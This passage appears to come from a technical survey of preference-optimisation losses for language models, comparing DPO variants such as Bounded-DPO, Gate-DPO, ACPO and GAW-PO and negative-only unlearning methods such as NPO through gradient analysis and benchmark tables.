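Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add a term for each side and drop the reference model. Let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The main part of their loss is

$$\max(0,\,1.5-\Delta)\cdot\sigma\!\left(-2.5(\Delta-1)\right)$$

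It pushes the two responses apart and becomes exactly zero once $\Delta$ reaches 1.5, when the chosen tokens are typically about 4.5 times as likely as the rejected ones. A likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 raises the chosen response throughout. For each token of the rejected response, a third term adds a penalty that grows as the token becomes unlikely:

$$0.1\cdot\log\!\left(1+e^{-\ell_t-1.25}\right)^{2.5}$$

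where $\ell_t$ is the token's log-probability, the exponent 2.5 applies to the logarithm, and the loss averages the penalty over tokens.

Let $D$ be the strength of the main part's push on $\Delta$. The gradient multiplies the chosen side by $D+0.1$, where the 0.1 comes from the likelihood term, and each rejected token by $D$ minus the slope of the penalty. At $\Delta=0$, $D$ is about 1.19, so the likelihood term supplies only 8% of the push on the chosen response. The penalty's slope there exceeds $D$ for rejected tokens with a probability below about 1.6%, so training raises those tokens, which puts a floor under their probability. After $\Delta$ passes 1.5, $D$ is zero and training pushes both responses up.

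Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback and compared SLIME with DPO. Arena-Hard uses difficult user requests, and a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's.

| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

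SLIME scored higher on MT-Bench for all three models. On Arena-Hard, the differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, and DPO scored higher on Llama. Qwen3-4B had scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before any of this training, so SLIME did little more than recover what that model had lost in supervised fine-tuning.

To see which terms mattered, Afanasyev and Iov removed them one at a time on Gemma3-4B. Without the chosen term, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Without the floor, it fell to 5.74. But keeping the floor and changing its exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score even more, to 5.66, and the scores for other exponents rose and fell without a pattern. The loss of 0.94 from removing the chosen term is much larger than this variation, but the floor's benefit could be due to chance in tuning the exponent.

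## Coefficients that follow the model's own probabilities

A fixed coefficient is a compromise between pairs, and one that suits a pair at first may not suit it later in training. In the earlier example, rejected-to-chosen ratios between 5/9 and 4/5 raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one, so a ratio of 2/3 worked. Suppose training makes the chosen response more probable, so that its gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length. Its squared norm falls from 4 to 1 and the inner product from 5 to 2.5, which moves the range of suitable ratios to 0.28 to 0.40. The ratio of 2/3 is now too high, and the chosen response starts to lose probability.

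Several newer losses therefore compute each pair's coefficients from the model's own probabilities. They use different quantities because their designers disagree about what is wrong with DPO.

### Equalising the two derivatives

AdaDPO and Balanced-DPO try to remove the imbalance between DPO's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities, which is a poor guide to how far each probability moves. In AdaDPO, Chen and colleagues put coefficients inside the logistic function, so the margin is $m'=\beta(\lambda_c h_c-\lambda_r h_r)$. If the coefficients are constants, the derivatives are

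$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_c}=-\frac{\beta\lambda_c\,\sigma(-m')}{\pi_c},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_r}=\frac{\beta\lambda_r\,\sigma(-m')}{\pi_r}$$

They have equal size when $\lambda_c/\lambda_r=\pi_c/\pi_r$. Differentiating by the probability ratios $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead gives $\lambda_c/\lambda_r=x_1/x_2$, which is $e^{h_c-h_r}$. AdaDPO keeps the rejected coefficient at 1 and sets

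$$\lambda_c=\mathrm{sg}\!\left[e^{\,h_c-h_r}\right]$$

Without the stop-gradient, the derivative of the coefficient would add terms to the gradient and upset the balance. Chen and colleagues used this second version in their experiments and found that the first gave nearly the same scores.

For whole responses, the raw ratio is far too large to use. The running example has log-ratios of +2 and −8, so the chosen coefficient would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Chen and colleagues cap it at 2. A gap of 0.69 between the log-ratios reaches the cap, so almost every correctly ranked pair would get a coefficient of 2. The cap doesn't change the coefficients of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. With a gap of −10, the chosen coefficient is 0.00005, so the loss barely raises the probability of the chosen response, even though the model still ranks the rejected one higher.

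The version in the main experiments divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, $n_c$ or $n_r$, before exponentiating:

$$\lambda_c=\min\!\left(2,\;\mathrm{sg}\!\left[e^{\,h_c/n_c-h_r/n_r}\right]\right)$$

Chen and colleagues made this change because training was less stable on long responses without it. The change also removes most of the coefficient's effect. If both responses have 200 tokens, a gap of 10 log units gives a coefficient of $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$, and the coefficient reaches its cap only at a gap of 139. At the gap of 10, the derivatives with respect to the whole-response ratios still differ by a factor of about 21,000. The loss balances the derivatives with respect to the average ratio per token, but DPO's were already within about 5% of each other.

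The coefficient can grow larger when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.005$, the smallest value tested, a gap of 139 corresponds to a DPO margin of only 0.69, so training could plausibly produce a gap that large.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each loss, trying every combination of four learning rates and four values of $\beta$. The table shows the best of the 16 settings for each loss and benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

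| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.5% | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 28.8% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.3% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench | 7.58 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings, but these are not 13 independent confirmations because the settings share one model, one dataset and one set of test prompts. It had the higher raw win rate in only 9 settings, about what chance would give, and its answers were shorter in 12. The Arena-Hard difference is not significant, and the MT-Bench difference is negligible. Chen and colleagues call the experiments preliminary in their conference abstract.

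Their test of the cap is harder to reconcile with the theory. At $\beta=0.01$, taking the better of two learning rates, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with a cap of 2, 40.5% with a cap of 2.5, 38.4% with a cap of 5 and 34.9% with a cap of 10. If the coefficient stayed near 1.05, it would never reach any of these caps. It may have risen well above 2 in these runs, in which case a higher cap brought the loss closer to exact balance and the model got worse. Or scores may vary by several points from run to run, which would make a lead of 1.9 points unremarkable. Neither explanation supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that balance is what limits DPO's performance.

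For Balanced-DPO, Ma and colleagues first tried multiplying the chosen coefficient by

$$\lambda=1+\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where the clipping confines the logarithm to a small interval. In their language-model runs the upper limit was 0.3. The log-probabilities of two whole responses usually differ by far more than that, so the formula works as a switch: the weight is 1.3 if the chosen response is the more probable one and 1 if it is not. A symmetric version lowers the weight to 0.77 in the second case.

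They also tried two placements for the weight. One puts it inside the margin. The other also subtracts a copy of the added part under a stop-gradient, so the loss keeps DPO's value and only its gradient changes. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses a related method, RC-DPO, which leaves the computed probabilities unchanged but multiplies the chosen gradient by a factor and divides the rejected gradient by the same factor.

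The final version of Balanced-DPO uses log-probabilities directly:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)},\qquad\lambda_r=1-\lambda_c$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the more probable response gets the larger coefficient. Since log-probabilities become more negative with length, the formula behaves much like SimPO's division by length. If every token has a probability of one half, a 200-token chosen response gets a coefficient of 1/3 and a 100-token rejected response gets 2/3. In the running example, with two responses of 200 such tokens at the start, the chosen coefficient is only 1.07 times the rejected one.

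The two coefficients also add up to 1, whereas DPO's add up to 2. When the chosen and rejected responses have similar probabilities, Balanced-DPO is therefore close to DPO with half the $\beta$, so comparing them at the same $\beta$ doesn't isolate the effect of changing the balance between chosen and rejected responses.

Ma and colleagues tested the losses on an artificial task with 20 prompts and 20 possible responses, and on Llama 7B with SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately. Trained scoring models rated the language model's answers. Lower harm scores are better.

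| Loss | Artificial task, reward | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | SafeRLHF, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | −0.69 | −1.94 |
| Clipped weight, never below 1 | 4.56 | −0.21 | −2.55 |
| Clipped weight, symmetric | 5.40 | −0.81 | −1.82 |
| Balanced-DPO, final version | 4.45 | +0.78 | −4.13 |

The symmetric weight did best on the artificial task and worst on the language model, where its validation loss sometimes jumped. The symmetric version with the other placement has exactly the same three SafeRLHF scores, which is surprising for a separate training run. The final version clearly beat DPO on SafeRLHF. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it improved the harm score from −2.98 to −3.81 and left helpfulness nearly unchanged, at 1.45 against 1.38.

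These gains are larger than AdaDPO's, but they are hard to attribute to balance. The coefficients barely differ for responses of similar length, and the length correction or the smaller effective $\beta$ could explain the improvement just as well.

### Limiting how far the rejected response falls

Cho and colleagues see a different fault, that DPO can reduce its loss indefinitely by making the rejected response less likely. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Dividing the mixture by the reference probability gives $\lambda e^{h_r}+1-\lambda$, so the loss is

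$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta h_c-\beta\log\!\left(\lambda e^{h_r}+1-\lambda\right)\right)$$

The mixture stays above $1-\lambda$ times the rejected response's reference probability, however improbable that response becomes. At $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the rejected side can therefore add at most 0.069 to the margin, and any further increase must come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the loss reaches its minimum only when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0.

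The mixture works as an adaptive coefficient, with no need for a stop-gradient. Differentiating the second term by the rejected log-probability gives

$$\lambda_r=\frac{\lambda e^{h_r}}{\lambda e^{h_r}+1-\lambda}$$

while the chosen coefficient stays at 1. At $\lambda=0.5$, the value that Cho and colleagues recommend, this is simply $\sigma(h_r)$.

| Rejected log-ratio | Rejected coefficient (λ = 0.5) |
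|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 |
| −4 | 0.018 |
| −8 | 0.0003 |

For a response of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −4 means that each token's probability has fallen by an average of 2%, and by then the loss has almost stopped pushing down the rejected response. After that, the loss resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

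The coefficient also adjusts when the two gradients overlap. Suppose the chosen and rejected gradients have squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. The rejected response's probability then stops changing when its coefficient is 5/9 of the chosen one's. In Bounded-DPO this ratio starts at 1/2, so the rejected response at first becomes more likely along with the chosen one. This increase raises its coefficient until the ratio reaches 5/9, at a rejected log-ratio of about +0.22, and the rise stops. The chosen response keeps gaining probability. No fixed coefficient could hold the rejected response steady for every pair, because the ratio needed depends on the gradients.

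Cho and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is zero. If a pair's loss never increases, its margin never becomes negative, so $h_c$ is at least $\log(\lambda e^{h_r}+1-\lambda)$, which is at least $\log(1-\lambda)$. The chosen response therefore keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, or half of it at $\lambda=0.5$. This guarantee requires that the pair's loss never increase, but in ordinary training on many pairs, an update for one pair can raise the loss on another.

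In the 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback, Bounded-DPO raised the probabilities of chosen responses, lowered those of rejected ones, and stayed close to the reference model. DPO tends to raise the probabilities of responses absent from the training pairs, but Bounded-DPO avoided this in a small simulation with four responses per prompt.

On IFEval, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 74.28 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25.25 and 72.73 for DPO. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 29.95 with Bounded-DPO and 27.45 with DPO. The nearest competing loss was 0.6 to 0.9 points behind in each case, and these were again single runs. Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ tested, which is more persuasive than any single score, though a lucky or unlucky DPO run would affect all those comparisons.

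Mouiche and Bahi locate the fault more narrowly. In their view, suppressing a rejected response does harm once the response is already very improbable, because the squeezing effect then takes probability from other responses as well. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate under a stop-gradient:

$$g=\sigma\!\left(\alpha(s-\tau)\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta(h_c-g\,h_r)\right)$$

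Here $s$ measures how probable the rejected response is under the current policy. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with $\tau=0.10$. In the other, it is the tenth percentile of those probabilities, with $\tau=0.005$, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger the gate. Both versions use $\alpha=50$ and compute a single gate for the whole response.

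With the geometric mean, the gate is 0.99 when the typical token probability is 0.20, 0.5 when it is 0.10, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Since $s$ cannot be negative, the gate cannot fall below $\sigma(-\alpha\tau)$. This minimum is 0.007 in the first version and 0.438 in the second, so the second version removes at most 56.2% of the rejected coefficient.

This gate depends on the rejected response's absolute probability, whereas Bounded-DPO measures how far that probability has fallen since the start of training. A 200-token response whose tokens each start at probability 0.5 would have to lose 322 log units before the gate closed halfway. For an off-policy response with a typical token probability of 0.05, the gate is nearly closed at the first step. Much of the gate's effect may therefore be to screen out rejected responses that the model was already unlikely to produce.

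The gate has two effects on the gradient:

$$-\beta\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta(h_c-g\,h_r)\right)\left[g_c-g\,g_r\right]$$

The gate directly weakens the push on the rejected response. It also slows the growth of the margin when the rejected log-ratio is negative, so the shared weight stays larger and the chosen response keeps receiving a useful push. A fixed coefficient inside the logistic function also has both effects, but Gate-DPO limits them to improbable rejected responses. Mouiche and Bahi checked the second effect by computing the shared weight during training. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data, the weight fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% under either gate. Gating slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

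The table shows how log-probabilities changed for that model and dataset. Cal-DPO adds a penalty that pulls $\beta h_c$ towards +1/2 and $\beta h_r$ towards −1/2.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
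| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

With Gate-DPO, the probability of the chosen responses rose slightly instead of falling sharply as it did with DPO, and most of the unrelated responses avoided a similar fall. However, the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 40% smaller than with DPO. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a smaller gap is no loss if the larger one came from lowering the probability of all responses, and the last column gives some support for this.

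Cal-DPO did nearly as well as the gated losses by giving each response a fixed target instead of using a gate. IPO, which also has a finite target, prevented most of the fall. These losses stop rewarding the model for lowering the rejected response's probability ever further, and that seems to matter more than which signal the gate uses.

The chosen responses gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight settings. With Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, they fell by 7.33 under DPO but rose by 11.82 under Gate-DPO. With LLaMA-7B, DPO had caused little such fall, and the rejected responses rose by 0.08 with the tenth-percentile gate on Anthropic's data. Mouiche and Bahi attribute this rise to the overlap between the two gradients.

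### A target that depends on length

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *ACPO*. They argue that displacement is especially damaging in these models because, when correct descriptions of an image lose probability, the model relies on which words usually follow in text and describes objects that are not in the image.

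Their loss weakens the penalty on the rejected response as the margin passes a target proportional to the combined length of the two responses. The rejected coefficient is

$$\lambda_r=\mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{\beta h_c-\delta(n_c+n_r)}{\beta h_r}\right]$$

with limits of 0.3 and 0.95 in the experiments. It is the solution of $\beta h_c-\lambda_r\beta h_r=\delta(n_c+n_r)$. When the rejected log-ratio is negative and the margin is below the target, the solution exceeds 1, and the upper limit applies. As the ordinary margin passes the target, the coefficient falls.

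With $\delta=0.1$, the targets are very high. A pair of 100-token answers has a target of 20, and at that margin $\sigma(-m)$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The coefficient would start to fall only after the gradient had practically vanished, so it would stay at 0.95 throughout the useful part of training, the same value Huang and colleagues gave their DPO-Shift baseline. The formula can have more effect on short answers, such as those in the multiple-choice and text-reading tasks in their data. With 10 tokens in total, the target is 1, and the coefficient can reach its lower limit while training is still active.

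The formula also works poorly when the rejected response has become more likely than under the reference model. The denominator is then positive and the numerator usually negative, so the coefficient drops to its minimum and the loss does the least to lower that response's probability. Huang and colleagues' analysis of the limits covers only rejected responses with negative log-ratios.

In this dataset, some rejected responses copy their opening from the chosen response and then continue without access to the image. DPO's chosen and rejected terms cancel exactly on the shared opening, because the tokens and contexts are the same. With a smaller rejected coefficient, some of the upward push on the opening remains, 5% when the coefficient is 0.95 and 70% when it is 0.3. Part of any rise in the chosen response's probability may therefore come from words that both responses share.

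Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 14 and 8 billion parameters on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. With DPO, the average chosen reward ($\beta h_c$) rose, then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. With ACPO, the chosen reward ended near +10 and the rejected reward near −20.

| Training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
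| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

ACPO undid the damage that DPO caused. It also raised the 14B model's score on MM-IFEval, a test of instruction-following with images, from 0.480 to 0.570, while DPO raised it only to 0.500. For the 14B model, a fixed factor of 0.95 achieved almost the same POPE score as ACPO, as expected from the arithmetic for long answers. For the 8B model, the fixed factor gave no improvement over DPO, so the adaptive coefficient may have helped there. Other researchers cannot repeat the comparison without the proprietary data.

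### Weights for single tokens

All the losses so far assign one rejected coefficient to a whole response. To spare the correct parts of a wrong answer, Dutulescu and colleagues give each rejected token $t$ its own weight $w_t$ in GAW-PO (October 2026). If $g_t$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability, the chosen response changes in proportion to

$$\lVert g_c\rVert^2-\sum_t w_t\,(g_t\cdot g_c)$$

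The tokens with the largest inner products do the most harm to the chosen response, so GAW-PO gives them the smallest weights. It compares each token's gradient with that of the chosen response in the same pair and with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset, and takes the larger inner product as the token's score $s_t$. The weight is

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

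The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a token that directly conflicts with the chosen response gets less than three quarters of its DPO penalty. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO also roughly halves the overall penalty on rejected responses.

In one of Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a data structure and no other text, and the rejected answer starts with a marker that opens a code block. That marker gets a large weight, but it gets a small one in another example where the prompt doesn't forbid it.

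Full gradients for every token would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues compute them only for a small set of added parameters that represent the main directions of each weight matrix. The resulting token weights depend on each token's context, but they are computed once, on the starting model, and stay fixed as the model changes during training. Computing them took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

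A 7B Olmo 3 model trained with GAW-PO on about 209,000 pairs averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks and three seeds. The same model averaged 41.02 with DPO and 41.34 with TIS-DPO, another method that weights tokens. GAW-PO led on eight benchmarks, but two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and the programming test LiveCodeBench, account for about 70% of its average lead over DPO. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8 and DPO 33.3. The learning rates also differed, at $10^{-5}$ for GAW-PO and $2\times10^{-6}$ for DPO, so the weights may not explain all of the difference.

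A second experiment used the same learning rate for both and varied $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two losses performed similarly at large values. DPO did best around 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO reached its best average there, 47.82, which was higher than DPO's at any $\beta$. Dutulescu and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with simpler ones:

| Rejected-token weights (β = 0.002) | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ |
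|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.9 |

These controls separate two explanations that the other papers do not. A constant weight of 0.489 prevented the collapse and recovered most of the performance. Choosing the weights by gradient added another 2.09 points. More than half of that gain came from HumanEval+, a programming test, and on the mathematics benchmarks the constant weight did about as well as the gradient-chosen weights.

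The HumanEval+ result may also be fragile. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the average chosen gradient with two cluster averages, the score dropped to 63.0, although four or eight clusters brought it back to about 75.6.

### Whether better likelihoods meant better answers

In the running example, both responses have 200 tokens, each token starts with a probability of one half, and the log-ratios are now +2 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one. The last column gives the rejected coefficient divided by the chosen one under each method's usual settings. This ratio varies widely between methods.

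| Method | Supposed fault of DPO | Quantity that sets the coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaDPO, length-normalised | Unequal derivatives by probability | Gap between log-ratios per token | 0.95 |
| Balanced-DPO, final version | Unequal derivatives by probability | Absolute log-probabilities | 0.93 |
| Bounded-DPO | No limit to the gain from suppression | Rejected log-ratio | 0.0003 |
| Gate-DPO, either version | Suppression of improbable responses | Absolute token probabilities | 1.00 |
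| ACPO | Suppression beyond a sufficient margin | Margin and length | 0.95 |
| GAW-PO | Equal penalty for useful and harmful tokens | Overlap of token gradients | about 0.49 |

Bounded-DPO has almost stopped suppressing the rejected response at a point where Gate-DPO has not yet begun to reduce this suppression. If both improve on DPO, the exact ratio between the chosen and rejected coefficients for a given pair is unlikely to be critical.

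It is much less certain whether the improved probabilities produce better answers. Mouiche and Bahi asked GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare answers from gated and ungated models. The gated versions came out ahead in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. But every comparison used the same 30 prompts, and a win rate from 30 independent verdicts has a standard error of about 9 points. Half of the comparisons involved LLaMA-7B, whose chosen responses on UltraFeedback had gained probability under ordinary DPO, so repairing a fall in that probability cannot explain the gated version's wins over DPO.

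The ACPO experiments link the chosen reward to hallucination more directly, since ACPO improved on DPO in both. But IPO barely changed the chosen reward in the same experiments, and the 14B model trained with it still scored 88.7 on POPE, compared with 86.9 for DPO. Avoiding heavy suppression may have mattered more than making the chosen response more likely.

A model can also lose ability even when the probability of the chosen response holds steady. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a DPO loss with an added supervised term. The chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2, and the model still lost ability on some tasks. The paper does not attribute this decline to a particular cause, but a fall in the chosen probability cannot have been the reason.

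The only evidence for AdaDPO and Balanced-DPO is their scores. Chen and colleagues leave the effect on displacement to future work, so we cannot tell from their results whether a more probable chosen response helped.

Random variation could explain any of the smaller gains. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 DPO variants on a 1.5B model with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds, which is about the size of AdaDPO's 1.9-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 and Bounded-DPO's leads of 1.6 to 2.5 points. The benchmarks and models differ, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but single runs are not enough to establish gains this small.

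## Learning from rejected responses alone

Most of the losses so far train on pairs, and even KTO, which doesn't, uses good examples as well as bad ones. Good examples can be missing or unreliable. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) found that both answers were unsafe in 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for safety and helpfulness. DPO would raise the probability of one unsafe answer in each of those pairs. A negative-only loss avoids this by using only rejected responses, but it doesn't specify which other responses should become more likely.

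### Gradient ascent

Researchers have studied negative-only losses mostly for unlearning, the removal of selected content from a trained model. The content might be private data, copyrighted books or knowledge useful for making weapons. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but usually costs too much.

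Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on each example. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which means minimising $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This quantity has no lower limit, and the push to reduce it doesn't weaken as the response becomes less probable, because the softmax gives improbable tokens larger gradients.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model's general ability soon drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish. The quality of the forgetting also improves only briefly before it gets worse, because Zhang and colleagues measure it against a model that never saw the forget set, and that model still writes fluently.

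### Deleting the chosen term from DPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the chosen response. Removing $\beta h_c$ from the DPO loss leaves $-\log\sigma(-\beta h_r)$. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by $2/\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta h_r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

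Since $r=e^{h_r}$, differentiating by the log-probability of the rejected response gives its weight in the gradient:

$$2\,\sigma(\beta h_r)=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Gradient ascent has a weight of 1 throughout training. NPO's weight also starts at 1, because $r=1$ when the policy equals the reference model, but falls as the response becomes less likely.

| Log-ratio of the rejected response | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
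|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |

As $\beta$ goes to zero, $r^\beta$ goes to 1 for every $r$, so the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The NPO loss cannot go below zero, but it approaches zero only as the response's probability does, so the log-ratio still falls without limit, though more slowly than under gradient ascent. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers a response's log-probability by 1 at every step, and that the gradient of the log-probability keeps the same length. Under NPO, the log-ratio after $t$ steps is roughly $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(2\beta t)$ for large $t$. At $\beta=0.1$, this is about −53 after 1,000 steps and −76 after 10,000, compared with −1,000 and −10,000 for gradient ascent.

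Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression with two classes, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. They assume that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. They describe the collapse under NPO as exponentially slower.

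The theorem is narrower than that description suggests. It defines distance as how far the logits move on the forget examples, so it doesn't directly address damage to other inputs, which is what collapse means in practice. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the language-model experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the weight shrinks on all examples together, AdamW cancels part of the slowdown.

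### Unlearning fictitious authors

The main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to remove what it had learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the authors to be forgotten. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Model utility measures performance on the retained authors and general knowledge.

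When the task was to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. A developer would have to stop training at the right step, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicts it. NPO stayed near its best forget quality for several epochs. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary supervised training on the retain set, did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

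Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated these comparisons in *Distribution Preference Optimization* as baselines for their own method. The table gives forget quality, then utility, averaged over five seeds at the epoch with the best forget quality. The model's utility was 0.62 before unlearning.

| Method | Forgetting 1% | Forgetting 5% | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.000008 / 0 |
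| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.000003 / 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| DPO with retain loss | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.0001 / 0.02 | 0.0000005 / 0.05 |

NPO is far better than gradient ascent at making a model forget, but without the retain loss, the model still lost almost 90% of its utility when trained to forget 20 authors. The shrinking weight limits how strongly training lowers the probability of each rejected response, but it doesn't protect other responses. NPO's reference model doesn't protect them either, because NPO uses it only to measure how far the rejected response's probability has fallen.

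A retain loss is one kind of anchor, a term that keeps the model near a reference distribution, or near its own samples, while training suppresses something. Zhang and colleagues expected it to help utility and were surprised that it also improved forgetting. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as they increased its weight from 0 to 2, but was lower at 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts, which leads to fluent answers with wrong details. A model that had never heard of these authors would answer the same way. With retain weights of 5 and 12, they got forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 even when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

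The DPO row shows that adding a chosen response just to have one can do harm. Unlearning studies that use DPO typically choose "I don't know" or a similar refusal as that response. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also claimed ignorance on common-sense questions.

### Later unlearning studies

On other data, NPO has removed either too much knowledge or too little. Qin and colleagues also tested it on the BBC news articles in MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. After training with NPO alone, the model's score for retained knowledge fell from 54.3 to 0, as it did under gradient ascent. With a retain loss added, the score fell only to 40.5, and the model lost nearly all word-for-word recall of the articles. But it still scored 54.6 on questions about them, compared with 62.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model retrained without the articles.

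*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that NPO removed almost no hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, as measured by WMDP questions. A second test measured how much Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew about the Harry Potter books. Lower scores are better in the WMDP and Harry Potter columns. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Harry Potter | MMLU |
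|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
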